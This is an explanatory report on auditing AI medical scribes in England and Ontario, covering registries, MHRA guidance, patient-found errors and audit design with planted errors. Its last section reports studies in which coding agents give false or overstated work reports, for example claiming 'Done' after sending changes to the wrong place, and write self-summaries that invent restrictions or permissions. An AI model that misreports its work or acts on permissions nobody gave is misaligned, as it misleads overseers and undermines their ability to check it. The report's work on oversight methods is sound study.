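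Suppliers can join NHS England's national ambient voice registry by certifying themselves. The registry had 19 suppliers in January 2026, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026), and has since grown to 30. Suppliers must submit evidence that their product has brought benefits in the NHS, but NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" on what they send and endorses none of them. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* makes the local organisation responsible for all assurance.

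Being on the English registry is therefore weaker evidence of a product's accuracy than being on the Ontario list, where clinicians had at least read two notes from each product. England has the advantage of telling local organisations to keep checking products after they buy them, but how well this works depends on whether busy GP practices have anyone to do the checking.

### Whether an English scribe is a medical device

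The Ontario auditors cited the UK as an example. They wrote that since April 2025 NHS England had told organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported at the end of August that 27 scribes were in use in England and that none was regulated as a medical device.

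The UK position on whether AI scribes are medical devices changed between the two reports. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), an October notice, required suppliers to have Class I medical device status, and the registry still did in January 2026. On July 29, the regulator published new guidance, MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under it, a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes (such as the standard code for a condition named in the conversation) for a clinician to review.

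The newer account therefore holds for ordinary scribes, but the guidance doesn't exempt every product sold as one. A product that suggests diagnoses, or orders tests without a clinician's approval, is still a medical device. Whether "none" is right for the 27 products depends on what each one does and how its maker advertises it.

The old rule offered less protection than the Ontario auditors implied, because a scribe could carry a Class I label without any independent body having compared its notes with recordings. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and the law requires outside certification only from Class IIa upwards. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Complex and largely uncharted* notes that many scribes were in use under a classification their makers had certified themselves.

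The new position removes some duties that apply after a product is on sale. Makers of medical devices must monitor their devices' performance and report serious incidents to the MHRA. For ordinary scribes, hospitals must instead rely on their own incident reporting and on the supplier's safety case, which an NHS standard requires whether or not the product is a device.

Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that summarises a conversation is not a device. In another, a scribe with identical functions is a device because its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians is concerned that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of their marketing, and about how much responsibility now falls on individual clinicians and trusts.

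The MHRA's guidance treats hallucinations, such as the diagnosis some scribes added in Draper's prostate consultation, as unintended outputs, which don't automatically give software a medical purpose or change its regulatory status. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the risk through design, and ranks warnings as the weakest form of protection, but it has little power to enforce that expectation for products outside the device rules.

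BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who said it relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess. Experts also warned about lossy compression, in which software discards sound it classifies as unimportant before transcribing the rest. If a supplier keeps only the compressed version, an auditor who plays it back may not hear what the scribe lost.

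NHS England's joint letter to hospital boards, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), says that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving what a scribe writes. It says boards should consider automation bias, monitor risks and make sure their contracts let them check performance, including when the supplier updates its AI model. Such a contract would address part of the Ontario dispute by giving a hospital the right to a new test when an old one no longer describes the product. But the letter does not ask boards to measure how many errors their staff catch.

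These rules may change again. In September 2026 the regulator, the MHRA, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, which makes recommendations for a future framework.

### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, began its research after people complained that AI scribes were causing errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April and on experiences sent in by another 44 people. Several of these 44 had found errors that their clinician had missed. One, who worked in health care, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another, who had a communication disability, found that the notes on the NHS app matched neither their memory of the appointment nor what they had meant to say.

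Stanciuc describes more cases from the watchdog:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had it.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A record said that a doctor had told the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

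These cases include an omission, an invented detail and two altered details. Clinicians had apparently missed many of these errors, unlike those in the Ontario test. Complaints like these can't be used to calculate an error rate, and some patients may have blamed a scribe for a mistake that a person made. One person said a letter to their GP was more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

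Patients are also poorly placed to report these errors. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but patients who don't know a scribe was used can't connect it with a mistake in their record.

The poll also suggests that some patients may withhold information when a scribe is used, which comparing the note with a recording cannot detect. Only 23% of people would be comfortable with a scribe while discussing domestic abuse, compared with 48% at a routine health check. One patient who learned afterwards that a scribe had been used wrote that they would have kept some things from the GP had they known. If a patient does not mention abuse because the software is listening, the note may be faithful and complete by every measure and still lack the most important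 fact.

### Drafts, signed notes and paperwork

| Body | What it examined or requires | Draft, signed note or paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Ontario | Two notes per product, plus vendors' documents | Drafts and paperwork |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Evaluators' comments and procurement files | Paperwork, including the results of the draft test |
| Canada Health Infoway | Vendor testing and live demonstrations | Product output before any clinician signs it |
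| NHS England | Whether suppliers' registry documents are complete | Paperwork |
| Local NHS organisations | Audits of clinical documentation, as national guidance tells them to do | Could cover drafts and signed notes |
| MHRA | A product's intended purpose and advertised claims | Paperwork |
| Healthwatch England | A poll and patients' accounts of their records | Finished records, but only the errors patients noticed |

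Only the local audits could produce an error rate for signed notes, and NHS England lets the organisations that carry them out decide much of the method. Healthwatch England wants regulators to set consistent national standards for these tools, covering the duty of clinicians and staff to check summaries and how they should check them. In its poll, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable with an AI scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking what it wrote.

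## Designing a check on the summary and its reviewer

To measure the error rate in signed notes, auditors need three things from the same visit: the recording (or a checked transcript), the AI's draft and the signed note. A police force would use the camera footage, the first draft and the filed report. A company would use the recording of a meeting, the draft minutes and the version it sent out.

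### Comparing the three texts

With all three texts, auditors can separate the scribe's errors from the doctor's, and corrections from other edits, as in these examples from the knee consultation:

| Recording | Draft | Signed note | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart amlodipine at 5 mg | 10 mg | 5 mg | Draft error, caught |
| Her ankles swelled | Nothing | Nothing | Draft error, missed |
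| Come back in four weeks | Four weeks | Six weeks | Error the GP added |
| "Probably osteoarthritis" | Probable osteoarthritis | Likely osteoarthritis | Edit, no error |
| Nobody mentions warmth | Nothing | Knee warm to touch | Ask the GP |

The recording can't settle the case of the warm knee, so it needs its own category.

The number of errors left in the signed notes is then:

draft errors × (1 − catch rate) + errors the doctor added

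The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' audit reported omissions in 18% of drafts, which is 180 omissions per 1,000 notes if each of those drafts had only one. If doctors catch 30% of them, 126 remain. The 30% is an assumption, close to the third of planted errors that physicians caught in Biro's message study. If the doctors also delete ten relevant facts while editing, the final notes have 136 omissions.

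A hospital could halve the 126 by buying a scribe that omits half as much, provided its doctors keep checking as carefully as before. It could also keep the same scribe and raise the share of omissions its doctors catch from 30% to 65%. It can't compare these options if it counts only the errors in drafts.

The three texts need a shared identifier from the start. Taylor's team had no editing figures for most notes because of technical problems, and couldn't match the doctors' ratings to the scribe's data for nine visits.

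### The written standard and the reviewers

The auditors should write down what counts as an error before they read any notes, since Fox's experiment showed how much one change in the instructions can affect the result. They also need an "unresolved" label for cases like the warm knee, which some reviewers would otherwise count as errors and others wouldn't.

Two people who did not write the record should review each case separately. They can list the important facts in the recording before they see either note, because a checklist makes omissions easier to find. They should then get the draft and the signed note unlabeled and in random order. A reviewer who knows that a doctor has approved one version may go easier on it.

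A third person can settle disagreements. That person should also see a few deliberately false error claims, since the clinicians who checked Fox and colleagues' results accepted nearly every suspected error they saw. If the third person accepts the false claims too, the audit's error count is too high.

### How many notes to check

A computer should choose the notes at random, because doctors may skip the form on their busiest days, which are probably also when they check drafts least carefully. Most of Taylor's doctors rated fewer drafts than the team had asked for, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have biased their results.

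To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, auditors need about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² notes. For a rate near 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.0004, or about 456 notes. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many notes.

An audit that finds no serious errors in a random sample of 300 notes can't rule out a true error rate near 1%. If 1% of notes contained a serious error, a sample that size would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). At a 1% rate, a hospital that signs 10,000 notes a month would sign about 100 with serious errors.

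These calculations treat every note as independent, but notes by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. If auditors take *m* notes from each doctor and the correlation between one doctor's notes is *r*, they need 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many notes. With 20 notes per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 456 notes to about 890. With four notes per doctor, it rises only to about 524, so taking a few notes from many doctors is better.

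Some visits deserve extra attention, such as those with an interpreter or a change of medicine. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 notes are from such visits. A simple random sample of 456 would include only about 46 of them. The auditors could instead take 200 from the risky visits and 256 from the rest:

| | Risky visits | Other visits |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the month | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Notes checked | 200 | 256 |
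| Checked notes with a serious error | 30 (15%) | 10 (3.9%) |
| Notes that each checked note represents | 5 | 35.2 |
| Estimated notes with a serious error | 150 | 352 |

The overall rate is 502 in 10,000, or 5.0%. Dividing 40 by 456 would give 8.8%, which is too high because risky visits make up a much larger share of the sample than of the hospital's visits. Sampling extra notes from risky visits narrows the margin of error for those visits from about 10 points to 5, while the overall margin widens only from 2.0 to 2.2 points.

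The catch rate is harder to estimate because only drafts with errors count towards it. If 5% of 456 drafts had a serious error, only about 23 would count. A measured catch rate of 30% could then be wrong by 19 points in either direction.

### Errors that both reviewers miss

Auditors miss errors too, and the overlap between two auditors' independent findings gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose Ana finds 60 errors in a batch of notes, Ben finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. Ben found 40 of Ana's 60, or two-thirds. If he was equally good at finding the errors Ana missed, his 50 are two-thirds of all the errors, so there are 75. Together they found 70 (60 + 50 − 40), which leaves about five that both missed.

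This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which ecologists use to count animals. They mark some fish, release them and see what share of the next catch has marks. The formula is the first count times the second count, divided by the overlap.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors. Sixty are obvious, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each one. The other 40 are subtle omissions, and each reviewer has only a 10% chance of finding each one. On average, each reviewer finds 52 errors, and about 39 are on both lists. The formula estimates a total of about 70 errors, including four or five that both reviewers missed. They actually missed about 35, nearly all of them subtle omissions.

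Hospitals can reduce this problem by pairing reviewers who are likely to miss different things, such as the doctor who saw the patient and an outsider who listens to the recording. Software could be an extra reviewer, although it still misses most omissions. Even a well-chosen pair would miss a remark that the microphone didn't pick up and the doctor has forgotten.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If Ana's list also included ten things that weren't errors, the estimate would rise from 75 to 87.5. The third person should therefore settle disputed findings before anyone calculates it.

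### Planted errors

Planting errors gives auditors more material for measuring the catch rate, and the auditors know exactly what the doctor should have found. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least two decades. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener doesn't spot it in time, the software displays a message that they missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

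In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them. When they reported a threat, the software immediately showed whether it was false. If it was, they had to inspect the bag again with the false threat removed.

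**How many tests to plant.** Scores reached a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, after about 100 tests per screener. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. If a score has consequences for the screener, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests.

Few doctors could be tested on that many planted errors. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day, with an error planted in one of every 50 notes, would see two errors a week and need nearly a year to reach 100. But 50 such doctors would together see 400 in four weeks. That is enough to estimate their combined catch rate to within about 5 percentage points, though the margin would be somewhat wider if catch rates differ greatly between doctors.

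Hospitals should use planted errors to score departments and compare ways of reviewing, not to discipline individuals. EU rules require screeners with low scores to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Each doctor gets so few tests that a similar rule would penalize doctors partly for bad luck.

**Making them realistic.** For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario. In earlier interviews, screeners described a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. If false threats look artificial, screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

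Screeners also scored better on the false images than in covert tests, where they found 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to carry through security. Screeners who did well on the false images tended to do better in the covert tests too, so the false-image scores were useful for comparing screeners but overstated how many real threats they would find.

A hospital can make its planted errors realistic by copying ones its audits have found, such as a planned test recorded as done or a drug replaced by one with a similar name. Errors as obvious as those Draft One can insert would be too easy to find. To plant an omission, the software has to remove every mention of the fact. Raka and colleagues also suggest training doctors on notes whose facts are correct but whose emphasis is wrong, a fault that social workers have found in their drafts.

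The hospital also has to keep replacing the errors it plants. Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognize the stored images. With most scores near the top, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 tests in the last six months, up from 93 in the first six.

No planted error should reach a patient's file. The software can plant the error in a copy of the draft and keep the original. When the doctor presses "sign", the software would show her the planted error, restore the original wording without undoing her other edits, and ask her to check the note and sign again. Until she does, it should hold back any letters, prescriptions or orders that depend on the note. Urgent referrals should be exempt from planting.

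Doctors may stop reading once they find the planted error. Buser and colleagues mention a similar danger at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no false threat. Auditors can test for this by comparing how many of the scribe's own errors doctors catch in notes with and without a planted error.

Doctors should know that the hospital plants errors, but not which notes contain them. Patients should know too, because a software fault could put a false statement in their records. They should be able to refuse. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and someone outside the department should be able to stop it.

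A cautious hospital could start by sending actors to real clinics as patients, much like the airport's covert tests. This also tests how doctors review drafts during a normal working day, which a simulation centre can't fully reproduce.

A police force should not plant errors in real reports. An officer who reads a false statement, even briefly, may later remember it as true when testifying, and the defence could reasonably demand the altered draft. Planting the errors in reports of filmed mock incidents would avoid both problems.

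### Keeping recordings

An audit is easiest if the hospital keeps every recording, but that would create a large store of intimate conversations that someone could steal, leak or demand in a lawsuit. The hospital can keep far fewer if the software selects visits at random before they begin, keeps those recordings and deletes the others on the usual schedule. The doctor should not know which visits the software has selected, or she may check those drafts more carefully.

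Once the reviewers settle their disagreements, the hospital can delete the sampled recordings and keep the list of errors, with short extracts as evidence. The extracts are sensitive too. The AI company Anthropic uses AI-written summaries of how people use its models to decide what its staff should examine, and it applies the same access rules to those summaries as to the original conversations.

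Laws on recording and retention vary, so an organisation needs legal advice before it starts. Consent can also bias the result, because patients who don't want the hospital to keep their recording may be the ones discussing abuse or mental illness, and the scribe may do worse on those conversations. The audit should report how many patients refused and, where possible, what kinds of visits they had.

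### Summaries of what AI agents did

The same design applies to people who oversee AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by searching files, running programs and changing code. The log of an agent's actions is often too long to read, so people rely on the agent's own report on its work. The three records to compare are the log, the report and the person's decision to accept or question the work.

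Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. They also examined a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated the agent's success. One agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, even though it had sent its changes to the wrong place.

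The agents' reports are also incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that reports from 5,115 coding sessions mentioned only about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions, and readers wouldn't want a report on each one, so the omissions aren't necessarily a fault. Both studies used the same public collection of coding sessions, so their results may not hold for agents that do other kinds of work.

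A better test is whether a reader can answer questions about the work. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks. It answered 93% correctly when given the full record and 52% when given the agents' reports. In one task, the agent had found that changing a password could cause a server error for some users, but it didn't explain in its reports when this would happen.

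Two human annotators attributed more than half of the gap to matters that the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding another brief mention made no measurable difference. A reviewing standard should require enough detail to act on, because a checklist that accepts any mention would pass many reports that lack it. The agents answered 94% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but a supervisor would have to know which questions to ask.

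Having a separate model write the summary doesn't solve the problem. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026), a small model summarised agents' logs, and human raters judged 46% of its summaries unfaithful. When the model instead summarised a step-by-step record that software had built from the logs, with references back to them, the raters judged none of the 32 summaries unfaithful. The difference is large, though the sample was small and the researchers were testing their own method.

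Automatic checkers can also be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's checker accepted 67% of 99 claims, while a person checking them by hand accepted 36%. Yang and colleagues had better results using GPT-6 Astra in a detector that looks for specific kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model found only 60% when given a one-line request.

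Agents also write summaries for themselves when a task involves more text than they can process at once. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that 1.2% to 2.4% of these summaries contained restrictions nobody had set, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained permissions nobody had given. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers examined only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. Even rare invented permissions matter, because an agent may act on one before any person sees it.

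Much less is known about how well people catch these errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people checked an agent's answers with a standard display of its steps and with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster with the new display but were not clearly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

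Planted errors would allow a larger test, and researchers have already built suitable ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which researchers made five changes to how the working software in each project behaved. They confirmed that every change passed the project's existing tests but failed a new test written to detect it. The reviewers were language models, and most did better when software organised the evidence and linked it to its source. Researchers could test human supervisors by planting similar changes in agents' work, giving the supervisors only the AI-written summaries, and measuring what share of the changes they find before approving the work.
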